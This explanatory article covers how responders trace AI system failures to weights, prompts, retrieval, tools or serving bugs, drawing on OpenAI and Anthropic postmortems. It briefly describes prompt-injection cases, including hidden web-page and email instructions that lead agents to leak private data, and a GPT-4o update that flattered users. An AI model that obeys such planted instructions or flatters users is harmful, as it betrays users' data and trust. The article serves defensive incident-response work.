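# Tracing and Fixing Failures in AI Systems Whose Parts Change During Training

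## The parts of an AI system that change, and what an incident responder has to find out

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of a language model and the components around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The other components are written instructions, filters, stores of documents and the software that runs everything on servers. The organisation that trains the model is its developer. An organisation that builds a product on the model, or offers it to others, is a deployer, and the two are often different companies. When the system misbehaves, an incident responder at one of them, usually a team, has to find out which part is responsible, stop the harm and repair the part.

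The parts change separately, often without a new name on the product, which makes the responder's job awkward. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated list, give an idea of the pace. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two of its settings, and by mistake cut it at the "Extended" setting too. On 22 January it changed the standing instructions that give GPT-5.2 Instant its personality. It trimmed one thinking time again on 3 February, restored the Extended setting on 4 February, and updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February. A user who complained in mid-February that GPT-5.2 had got worse could have been reacting to any of these changes or to none of them.

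### Learned parts and written parts

Training produces some parts of an AI system, and people write others. This is the most important distinction for a responder, because a person can tell what a written part is for by reading it.

| Part | What it does | Where it comes from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the main model | Produce the text | Learned | Every few weeks or months, with a new model version |
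| Reward models | Score responses during training | Learned, from human or AI judgements | Between training runs |
| Safety classifiers | Flag or block harmful requests and answers | Mostly learned; people set the thresholds | Independently of the main model |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one task or customer | Learned | Whenever their owner trains them again |
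| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's text | Written | Within days, or after months |
| Retrieval store | Documents or saved notes that software looks up and adds to the model's input | Written, or saved from conversations | Continuously |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code, buy things | Written | On the schedule of whoever owns the tool |
| Serving stack | Routes requests to a model and generates its output | Written and configured, on physical hardware | With each software release or change of settings |

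A model version is a saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) that the developer releases under a name or date. The name can stay the same while the weights change. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, which it had launched in ChatGPT a year earlier, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The system prompt can change faster still, since changing it requires no training. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude's website and apps place a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic updates it periodically. These updates do not apply to the API, which deployers use to send requests from their own software, so the same model version can behave differently in the app and in a deployer's product. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want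 to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes an archive he keeps of these prompts. It includes one change to the Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt, three months after the original, and two to the Claude Opus 4 prompt, all without a new version number. Outsiders can see only some of the text, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses others in, for instance, chats with web search.

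A prompt can give a model information that its weights lack. A model's training data end at a cutoff date, and the Claude Opus 5 prompt that Willison (2026) quoted in August contains a notice about events after that date, with guidance on how to discuss them. A short instruction in a prompt can also do disproportionate damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an April 2026 instruction that limited the length of answers in its coding product. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

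Faults in the other parts can easily be mistaken for faults in the model. Classifiers screen inputs and outputs, and one that blocks too much looks to the user exactly like a model that refuses too much. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe a list of remembered topics that users can edit or delete, so two customers who send the same prompt to the same model may still be giving it different input. Tool failures are harder to notice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that looks up a customer's order history through a tool with a limit on requests. When the agent reaches the limit, it gives generic advice instead, although the model hasn't changed.

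*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. It attributed 27.2% of the severe incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, 14.1% to customers' misuse and 12.7% to operators' errors. Because it has no category for faults that training put into the weights, the study provides strong evidence about the systems around a model but very little about the model itself. It does establish that an unexpected answer may come from hardware (worn-out graphics processors produced gibberish, for example), settings, code or the way a customer used the service.

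### How training produces the weights

Pretraining comes first and consumes most of the data. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model, which has to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Each step nudges a great many weights by a tiny amount. The result, a base model, has absorbed a lot about language and the world, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

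Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same arithmetic on a far smaller and more deliberately chosen set of prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. OpenAI gets these responses from people and existing models. If an older model wrote some of the examples, its habits may pass to the new one, and a responder who looks only at the newest training run will not see where those habits came from.

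In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and the developer scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used in this way is a reward signal; it may come from a reward model, from a program that checks an answer, or from users' ratings. Developers combine several, and in the simplest arrangement the total for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum,

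$$R(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x, y),$$

where $r_i$ is one signal and $w_i$ the importance the developer gives it. Nobody has to supply the right answer, which is the attraction of the method and also its weakness: whatever earns a high score gets reinforced, including things the developer never had in mind. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training.

A ChatGPT update puts many changes through this process at once. As OpenAI describes it, staff often test many small adjustments to training independently, combine them into a single updated model, and evaluate that model for launch. The adjustments interact. Suppose that a signal that discourages flattery carries half of the total weight in $R$, and a developer adds a new signal worth a quarter of the old total. The old signal's share falls from 50% to 40%, although its own weight hasn't changed. In what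 it called an early assessment, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. OpenAI also believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Ten changes that can each be included or left out allow 1,024 combinations, and each further combination tested requires another training run.

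### Why a learned fault is harder to repair than a line of code

Chen and colleagues describe a code repair whose effects are easy to predict. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model, so an attacker could hide instructions in an innocent-looking request. The engineers added a short function that deletes characters in one numbered range. Anyone who reads the function can see which inputs it changes and that all others will pass through unchanged.

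No one wrote the behaviour that a model's weights produce, so there is no author to ask and no comment to explain the intention. The behaviour may depend on small contributions from a very large number of weights, and the same weights contribute to other behaviours that the developer wants to keep. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that some targeted edits to a model noticeably lowered its scores on several benchmarks.

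According to OpenAI, each update involves new post-training, which starts from a pretrained base model. A repair made directly in the released weights therefore doesn't carry over to the next version automatically, so someone has to carry it over, usually by changing the data or the rewards. If the examples or reward signal that caused the fault are still in place, a new run can recreate the behaviour, possibly through different weights that a patch aimed at the old location would miss. A developer who instead continues training from the faulty checkpoint may inherit the fault.

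Some parts of training are transparent. For example, the importance $w_i$ of a reward signal is a number that a person chose and can change in a second. But discovering its effect takes a training run and a set of tests.

### Incidents, containment and correction

Most policy work starts from the OECD's definition of an AI incident. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others and finds that they disagree mainly over near misses. The EU's AI Act, like the OECD definition, requires actual harm. The AI Incident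 Database includes near harm, and California's law SB 53 covers some events before any injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The broader definition of an incident, an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or comes close to it, is the sensible one for a responder, because the work of tracing the event is the same whether or not harm occurred. Microsoft's engineers use the word even more broadly, for any failure of the service. Almost half of the severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined were slow or unavailable services, and only 14.5% involved bad output. Counts of "AI incidents" from different sources are therefore hardly comparable.

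The responder has to find out when the failure began, whom it affects and whether it is still happening, and then which part caused it and what had changed in that part. A failure may well have more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends private data to a stranger. The causes include the page itself and the software that failed to filter it. The developer can improve the filter and the deployer can block the site without waiting for each other.

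Containment quickly stops or reduces harm but leaves its cause in place, while correction removes the cause. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that may stay for two weeks, and a permanent solution. A rollback, which restores an earlier version, can be either containment or correction. If the fault was a bad line in a prompt, restoring the old prompt removes the cause. If the fault was in the weights, restoring the old model version only contains it, because the data and rewards that produced it are unchanged and could produce it again in the next training run.

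Published figures tend not to separate ending an incident's impact from fixing its cause. Chen and colleagues found that code changes resolved only 7.6% of severe incidents, although code bugs had caused 21.5%, because engineers under time pressure preferred faster measures. The 7.6% counts incidents whose impact ended with a code change, so it does not measure how many of the bugs engineers fixed properly afterwards.

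### Three times and two measures of a fix

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template for incident reports includes an "end date" but leaves unclear whether this means the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Using three intervals avoids this confusion.

- Time to detection runs from the moment the failure first reaches users until the developer or deployer recognises it.
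- Time to containment runs from that recognition until a measure that stops or reduces the harm is in force.
- Time to correction runs from the same recognition until a system without the cause is in service.

Users are unprotected for the time it takes to detect a failure and then contain it. Detection often takes longer than containment and depends heavily on people. In Microsoft's data, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains some of the gap. Monitors do catch some failures quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

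A fast fix is little use if it does not work or breaks something else, so responders need two measures besides time. The first is success on the failing cases, which is the share of inputs that used to fail and now get an acceptable answer. The second is side effects, which are changes in behaviour on all other inputs. A simple way to measure the harmful ones is the share of previously good answers that have become bad. An average score over all inputs can hide both results, because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. A model's answers to the same question also vary, so a tester has to run each case several times.

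An invented example puts the five together. An airline runs a customer assistant on another company's model. On 2 March the developer releases a new model version, and the assistant starts telling some customers with non-refundable tickets that they will get refunds. An airline employee notices on 9 March, so the time to detection is seven days. On 10 March the airline adds a line to the system prompt that forbids promises of refunds, so the time to containment is one day. The assistant now correctly answers 170 of 200 recorded questions that had produced false promises, a success rate of 85%. But of 1,000 other questions that it used to handle well, it now gets 60 wrong, a side-effect rate of 6%. Most of these errors turn away customers who are entitled to a refund.

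Meanwhile, the developer finds that a new reward signal, built from customers' ratings, had favoured answers that gave good news. It reduces the weight of that signal, trains again and releases a corrected version on 6 April, 28 days after the airline recognised the problem. The airline removes its extra line. Now 196 of the 200 answers are correct (98%), and the side effects fall to 12 in 1,000 (1.2%). On 100 new questions about refunds, which the developer had not used while working on the repair, 91% of the answers are correct. This second result is the better guide to what customers will experience. The next model version arrives on 1 June with further changes to its rewards, and it fails 30 of the original 200 questions when the airline runs them again.

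## Records that link an output to a model version, its data and its settings

In the invented airline example, staff could ask the June model version the original 200 refund questions only because someone had saved them in March. The developer could connect the false promises to a reward signal because it had recorded which signals went into which version. Neither company could have replaced a missing record later, because an answer that nobody logged is lost and a model's weights contain no list of the data that shaped them.

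Tracing a failure depends on logs that show which model version and settings produced an output, and on a lineage record that shows which data, code, rewards and earlier models went into that version.

### One answer, traced backwards

Suppose that on 5 March the assistant promises a refund to a customer with a non-refundable ticket, and she complains when no money arrives. To trace her complaint to a cause, the airline and the developer would need entries like these.

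| Record | Entry for this answer | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | A unique code, with the time | Airline and developer |
| System prompt | Version 12, with its full text | Airline |
| Retrieved documents | Fare rules as they stood on 5 March | Airline |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, no fixed seed | Airline and developer |
| Model version | The release of 2 March | Airline and developer |
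| Server pool | Pool B, with its software version | Developer |
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights file | Developer |
| Training run | Code version, settings, starting checkpoint | Developer |
| Reward models | Customer-ratings model, version 3, and its weight in the total | Developer |
| Datasets | Snapshots of the prompts, examples and ratings | Developer |
| Earlier models | The older version that wrote some of the examples | Developer |

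The request identifier matters most because the entries are split between two companies' files. Without it, the developer would have to search thousands of similar questions by time and wording. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI users who report a problem can include a conversation ID, which lets OpenAI find the logs.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, suggests log fields that include the time, the user or program that made the request, the full prompt and answer, the model's name and version, the documents retrieved, the tools called and a session identifier. For agents, Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for each component, because a filter or parsing code can alter text on its way to or from the model. They also want a record of the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it,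 such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Sampling settings are easy to leave out and expensive to lack. A language model produces a score $z_i$ for every possible next token. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and picks a token at random according to them. A lower temperature $T$ favours the top-scoring tokens more strongly, and the seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Suppose that the refund answer turns on one choice between two tokens, and that the wrong one has a 10% chance at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ its chance drops to about 1.2%. A responder who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs 29 reruns at the original temperature but 245 at the lower one. Someone who tried 30 times at the wrong setting would probably see nothing amiss and doubt the customer.

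Because answers vary from run to run even with the right settings, the Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping the raw output.

Once the responder knows the model version, the remaining records are in the developer's files. The version name has to identify one particular checkpoint, because a developer can attach an old name to new weights. From the checkpoint, the responder can find the training run that produced it, and the run's configuration lists the reward models and datasets it used. Each reward model came from its own training run with its own data, as did the older model that wrote some of the examples, so the responder may have to trace those too.

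### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called its hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the weights file on a server in Pool B has the hash the developer recorded at the end of the training run, it is the same file. If the hashes differ, the responder learns that the weights differ but not whether the difference matters, because even two checkpoints one training step apart have unrelated hashes.

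Anyone can compute a hash, so developers also need a way to vouch for one. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source tool that does this for models of any format and size. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) explains how signing works. The producer hashes each of the model's files, such as the weights and the configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest cryptographically. The recipient checks that the signature belongs to someone they trust, then recomputes the hashes from their own copy of the files and compares each one with the manifest. The check fails if any file has been altered.

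A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that the files haven't changed since, but it doesn't cover what happened earlier. An insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and considers it worthwhile to sign again at publication. The coalition also acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

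Besides a model's files, a producer can sign statements about the model, such as which process and inputs produced it or what score it reached on a test. Signed statements about inputs would be the most useful for tracing a fault, but in September 2025 the open-source tool did not yet support them, though its makers planned to add them in future releases. A signature also doesn't make a statement true. If a developer lists the wrong dataset by mistake, the signature on that record is still valid. The only penalty in the coalition's scheme is that recipients who discover a false claim can trust the signer less afterward.

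Signing mostly helps people who download weights. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the tool, justifies signing on the grounds that a model's developer and deployer are usually separate. The airline, however, sends its requests to the developer's servers, so it never receives a file to hash and has to rely on the developer to say which version answered.

### Versioned runs, versioned datasets and change logs

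A developer's experiment-tracking software saves each training run's code version, settings, random seed, input data and resulting scores. Dataset versioning gives each snapshot of a dataset its own identifier, often a hash, and saves later edits as a new snapshot, leaving the old one intact. With both, the developer can list every recorded difference between two runs.

These tools record only what passes through them. If an engineer restarts a crashed run by hand with a different setting, or a script fetches "the latest" customer ratings when it starts, the record will be missing details that a responder may later need. Even a complete record does not explain a failure. The developer could learn from it that the ratings signal was new in March, but would need an experiment to establish that the signal caused the false promises.

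Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers to keep a change log for each new model version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods used to update the model, and any changes to other components, including the code that connects the model to its tools. The log gives the responder a dated list of possible causes. Its level of detail matters a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users combined many small adjustments, and a log with one line per release would have hidden the individual adjustments that OpenAI needed to know about.

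The same paper also calls for developers to keep documentation of the architecture, training methods, evaluation results and safety measures, in line with the EU AI Act, and to give it to investigators on request. For serious incidents, it asks for access to the same model version in the same runtime environment. Developers would therefore have to keep retired versions in working order, because investigators can't run a model from even a full description of it.

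Containment can also destroy evidence. When the airline adds its line about refunds on 10 March, it replaces the system prompt that produced the false promises. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to take forensic copies, including the model weights and the state of any database the system retrieves documents from, before they contain anything.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. A system card also covers the surrounding product. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports link to these documents, which saves investigators from collecting the same basic information again. A card is good evidence of what the developer knew, or was willing to publish, at a certain date. It can't establish which weights produced the answer a customer received on a given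 day, and a card written at launch goes out of date when the developer changes the weights but keeps the model's name.

A software bill of materials is a more formal, machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. Its original purpose is security. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, every organisation can check whether it has that library. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that these inventories should include AI models and the data they depend on. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketched what an AI version might contain, and in May 2026 the group listed 50 minimum elements (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

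Several of the list's 50 elements would help a responder directly, including each model's version, date and hash, the earlier models it descends from, and the types of training it went through. Each dataset has a hash and a provenance entry covering where the data came from, how it was cleaned and labelled and, for synthetic data, how it was created. However, the list is voluntary and has no separate element for reward models or system prompts. A conscientious developer could mention them under training methods or system components, but another could fill in every element and leave out the reward signal that had caused the airline's problem.

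SPDX and CycloneDX are the two dominant file formats, according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Both have extensions for machine learning. SPDX has an AI profile with fields for how a model was trained, and CycloneDX lets authors attach a model card to a model in the inventory. The format only determines where information goes, so an author can still leave a field blank. CISA's list of minimum elements, which applies to all software, adds nothing specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 guidance. It also lets authors omit files that are not code, which is sensible for ordinary software but means that an AI system's SBOM can leave out the training dataset.

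Bills of materials suit products that change a few times a year. CISA wants a new one for every version or update, but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm the companies that produce and operate it. It suggests making snapshots available through an API. An AI service whose system prompt may change within days has the same problem.

Comparing two bills of materials is probably the most useful thing a responder can do with them. Suppose the February version lists 60 datasets and the March version lists 61, of which one is new, two have different hashes and 58 are unchanged. The responder would examine the three new or changed datasets first. But the new dataset may not have caused the behaviour, and one of the 58 unchanged datasets may have, because the developer may have used it more heavily than before. To decide between them, the responder needs data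 attribution methods, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output.

### Gaps in the records

Outsiders can't easily check whether a bill of materials is complete. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate from the signature and outside the scope of its minimum elements, but suggests analysing the finished program to find components that the author failed to list. This can work for software libraries, which leave recognisable code in the program, but no comparable method will reliably recover a list of datasets from a file of weights.

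Adoption is still at an early stage. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the signing project, reports that NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue is adopting the signing standard. This is modest evidence because HiddenLayer is an interested party. The standard also concerns only the integrity of files, so a hub that verifies every signature may still have very little information about how the models were trained.

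EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it can be to explain a failure without the right records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would have needed the logs, the model's written reasoning and the change log of Copilot's defences. Even then, the written reasoning might not have settled the question, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

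Small gaps in the records add up. If each of the 11 entries in the airline's table survives in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all 11 survive in only 57%. A company can estimate its own rate before an incident by picking 100 old answers at random and trying to trace each one.

### Storage, trade secrets and privacy

Text takes up little storage. A million requests a day at 10 kilobytes each come to less than 4 terabytes a year. A single checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 2 terabytes, and a training run can produce many of them. Agents' logs also grow quickly if they include web pages and screenshots. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to decide during system design what they need to retain, and to delete older data on a schedule. A reasonable compromise for checkpoints is to keep every released version and only a sample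 of the intermediate ones.

Trade secrecy mainly affects the lower half of the table, because developers compete partly on their datasets and reward designs. Under CISA's rules, an author may withhold information but must mark it as withheld, to distinguish it from information the author doesn't have. The author should also have a process for answering questions about redacted information that is relevant to security. Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators. A developer can also publish the hash of a secret dataset without revealing its contents, and an inspector who later sees the dataset can use the hash to confirm that nobody has swapped it.

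Privacy is the most difficult of these constraints because the record a responder most wants is often a private conversation. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its engineers as they investigated faults in Claude. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. With a 30-day limit, the records of the airline's first false promises, from 2 March, would disappear on 1 April, five days before the corrected model version came out.

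Ezell and colleagues favour storing records for a default period, which the company extends when an investigation needs it, with anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. They would also allow longer storage from the outset where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. They suggest strict eligibility criteria for agreements under which the company stores nothing. These criteria lower the risk of misuse, but they don't help a customer who needs to investigate an answer that wasn't stored.

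User conversations can also enter training data, and the Coalition for Secure AI considers it essential to track which ones do and how they affect the datasets. Deletion requests can conflict with this record-keeping. If the developer erases a customer's rating at her request, it can no longer reproduce the exact dataset behind the March version, and the hash of the remaining data will not match the one on file. With a note of how many entries were removed and when, a later responder can at least tell a lawful deletion from tampering.

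## Telling a serving or prompt fault from a change in the model

A responder can use good records to find what differed between a good answer and a bad one, but usually several things differed at once. The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to keep the weights fixed and vary the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and the server. The responder then runs an old and a new model version with those things held the same. This order saves time because swapping a prompt takes minutes, and if the swap fixes the fault, nobody has to investigate a training run.

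Suppose the airline had edited its system prompt in the same week that the developer released the March model version. If the developer can still serve the February version, the responder can run the 200 refund questions through all four combinations of old or new prompt and old or new model. The (invented) counts of false promises might look like this.

| | February prompt and servers | March prompt and servers |
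|---|---|---|
| February weights | 4 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| March weights | 171 of 200 | 168 of 200 |

The false promises occur with the new weights, whether the prompt and servers are old or new. High counts in both cells of the right-hand column would have pointed to the prompt or the servers. A high count in the bottom right cell alone would have meant that the new prompt and the new weights fail only in combination. This is quite possible, because developers tune prompts to a particular model.

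"Fixed weights" should mean the same file with the same hash. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and this changes the weights without any training. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) kept the training and prompts of several open-weight models constant and varied only the precision. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and still picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but they introduced stereotypes in roughly 24% to 27% of open-ended answers, depending on the compression level, according to a judge model. Because that share varied so little, and Ferrara is unsure whether more compression means more bias, this is weak evidence that compression causes the stereotypes. It is better evidence that a build can pass short-answer tests and still have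 a problem in longer answers.

### Replaying old requests

A replay sends a recorded request through the system again with one component changed. The cleanest comparison is between the input tokens, before the model generates anything. The same software should always turn the same request into the same tokens, so a difference between two software versions isn't random variation and needs an explanation.

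OpenAI's engineers used this method in October 2025, after users complained that the company's coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team took versions of OpenAI's API software spanning several months and compared the raw tokens each had sent to the model. They found two extra newline characters around the model's tool description and, after further analysis, concluded that these were harmless.

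If the tokens match, the responder compares answers over repeated runs. If they differ, the difference may show where the fault is. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company where a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, a model that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. The software kept encoding users' questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the system still retrieved its usual number of documents, and the main model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days before a user complained. Replaying one bad question with documents saved before the rebuild would probably have shown that the main model was fine.

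The Codex team also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, so OpenAI removed them. To narrow down the possible causes, the team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the setup that customers used and deleted more than 60 feature flags. Each flag turns a piece of code on or off, so 60 of them allow about $10^{18}$ combinations.

Tibo reports no single large cause. The team found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug made some answers switch language mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Evaluations of two months of prompt changes, and of every version of the Codex client from 0.40 onwards, showed no decline. However, Fitch, an outside developer, traced a slowdown to version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025, which had stopped passing certain library settings to the programs that Codex launched.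 OpenAI merged a fix in January 2026, a day after he reported the cause. The evaluations covered versions from before and after the change but missed the slowdown. A replay can only reveal faults that the test environment can reproduce, and the test machines presumably did not depend on those settings.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is a detailed public account of serving faults that looked like a decline in the model itself. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three families of chips. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in this infrastructure overlapped.

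| Bug | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed 4 September; on every platform by 18 September |
| Improbable tokens received high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back 2 September |
| The search for the most probable tokens failed | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

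Anthropic's postmortem gives two dates for the start of the search failure. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of status notices from the time, gives 26 August.

The routing bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the number of ordinary requests sent to those machines, and in the worst hour of 31 August the share reached 16%. Users who had been sent to a wrong server also tended to stay on it. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, in this period had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing, so users' reports contradicted each other.

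On Bedrock, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic says the other two bugs did not reach outside platforms. Sending the same questions to Sonnet 4 through both Bedrock and Anthropic's API in late August would have held the model constant while varying the servers.

The token bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. This was the easiest of the three bugs to recognise, because a program can check for characters that don't belong. Anthropic has added such a test to its deployment process.

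### The workaround that hid another bug

The failed search was the hardest to diagnose, and it began with an earlier repair. Before choosing a token, Claude's serving software keeps only the most probable ones, adding them until their probabilities reach a combined threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, where the model should always choose it, and they added a workaround.

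The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, could convert some of the steps to 32 bits. In a hypothetical case, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.3015 and 0.3010, which both round to about 0.3008 in the 16-bit format that Anthropic used. If one step records the maximum as 0.3015 and the next keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least that high, no token qualifies and the most likely one is dropped.

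On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that removed the mismatch. The engineers also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding an unrelated bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search should have been inaccurate only for the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

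Replaying prompts was an unreliable way to diagnose this bug. According to Anthropic, the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually wrote a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault was below the model. They switched to an exact search, which was slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. A workaround can hide bugs its author doesn't know about, so engineers should test its removal as a separate change.

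### Why the evaluations missed them

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase to a load-balancing change that looked routine. Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

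The noise is easy to quantify. If a model passes a share $p_1$ of test tasks before a change and $p_2$ after it, the number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values set the error rates. With the usual choices, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ allows a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of catching a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 77%,

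$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.160 + 0.177)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}940,$$

or about 3,000 tasks per version. With 500 tasks per version, the chance of catching the same fall is only about 21%. The difference enters the formula as a square, so a one-point fall from 80% needs more than 25,000.

Intermittent faults are harder to detect because the unaffected requests dilute their effect. Suppose sending a request to the wrong server cut the success rate from 80% to 40% (Anthropic has not published the real effect). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would fall by a third of a percentage point, and detecting that would take nearly 250,000 tasks per version. With 16% misrouted, it would take about 680. But an engineer who tested the two types of server separately would need only about 20 tasks on each. Logging which server pool produced each answer can therefore help more than a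 bigger benchmark. A large benchmark also won't detect the fault if it runs on test servers that the routing bug doesn't affect. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

The comparison needs fewer tasks if both versions get the same ones and we count those whose result changes. If 6.5% of tasks go from pass to fail and 3.5% go from fail to pass, the net fall is again three points, but about 870 tasks are enough, because tasks that both versions pass or both fail no longer add noise. Repeating tasks also helps when answers vary from run to run, but it can't reveal a fault that none of the tasks trigger.

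### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints began in March 2026. This time the faults were in the software around the model, and Anthropic traced them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

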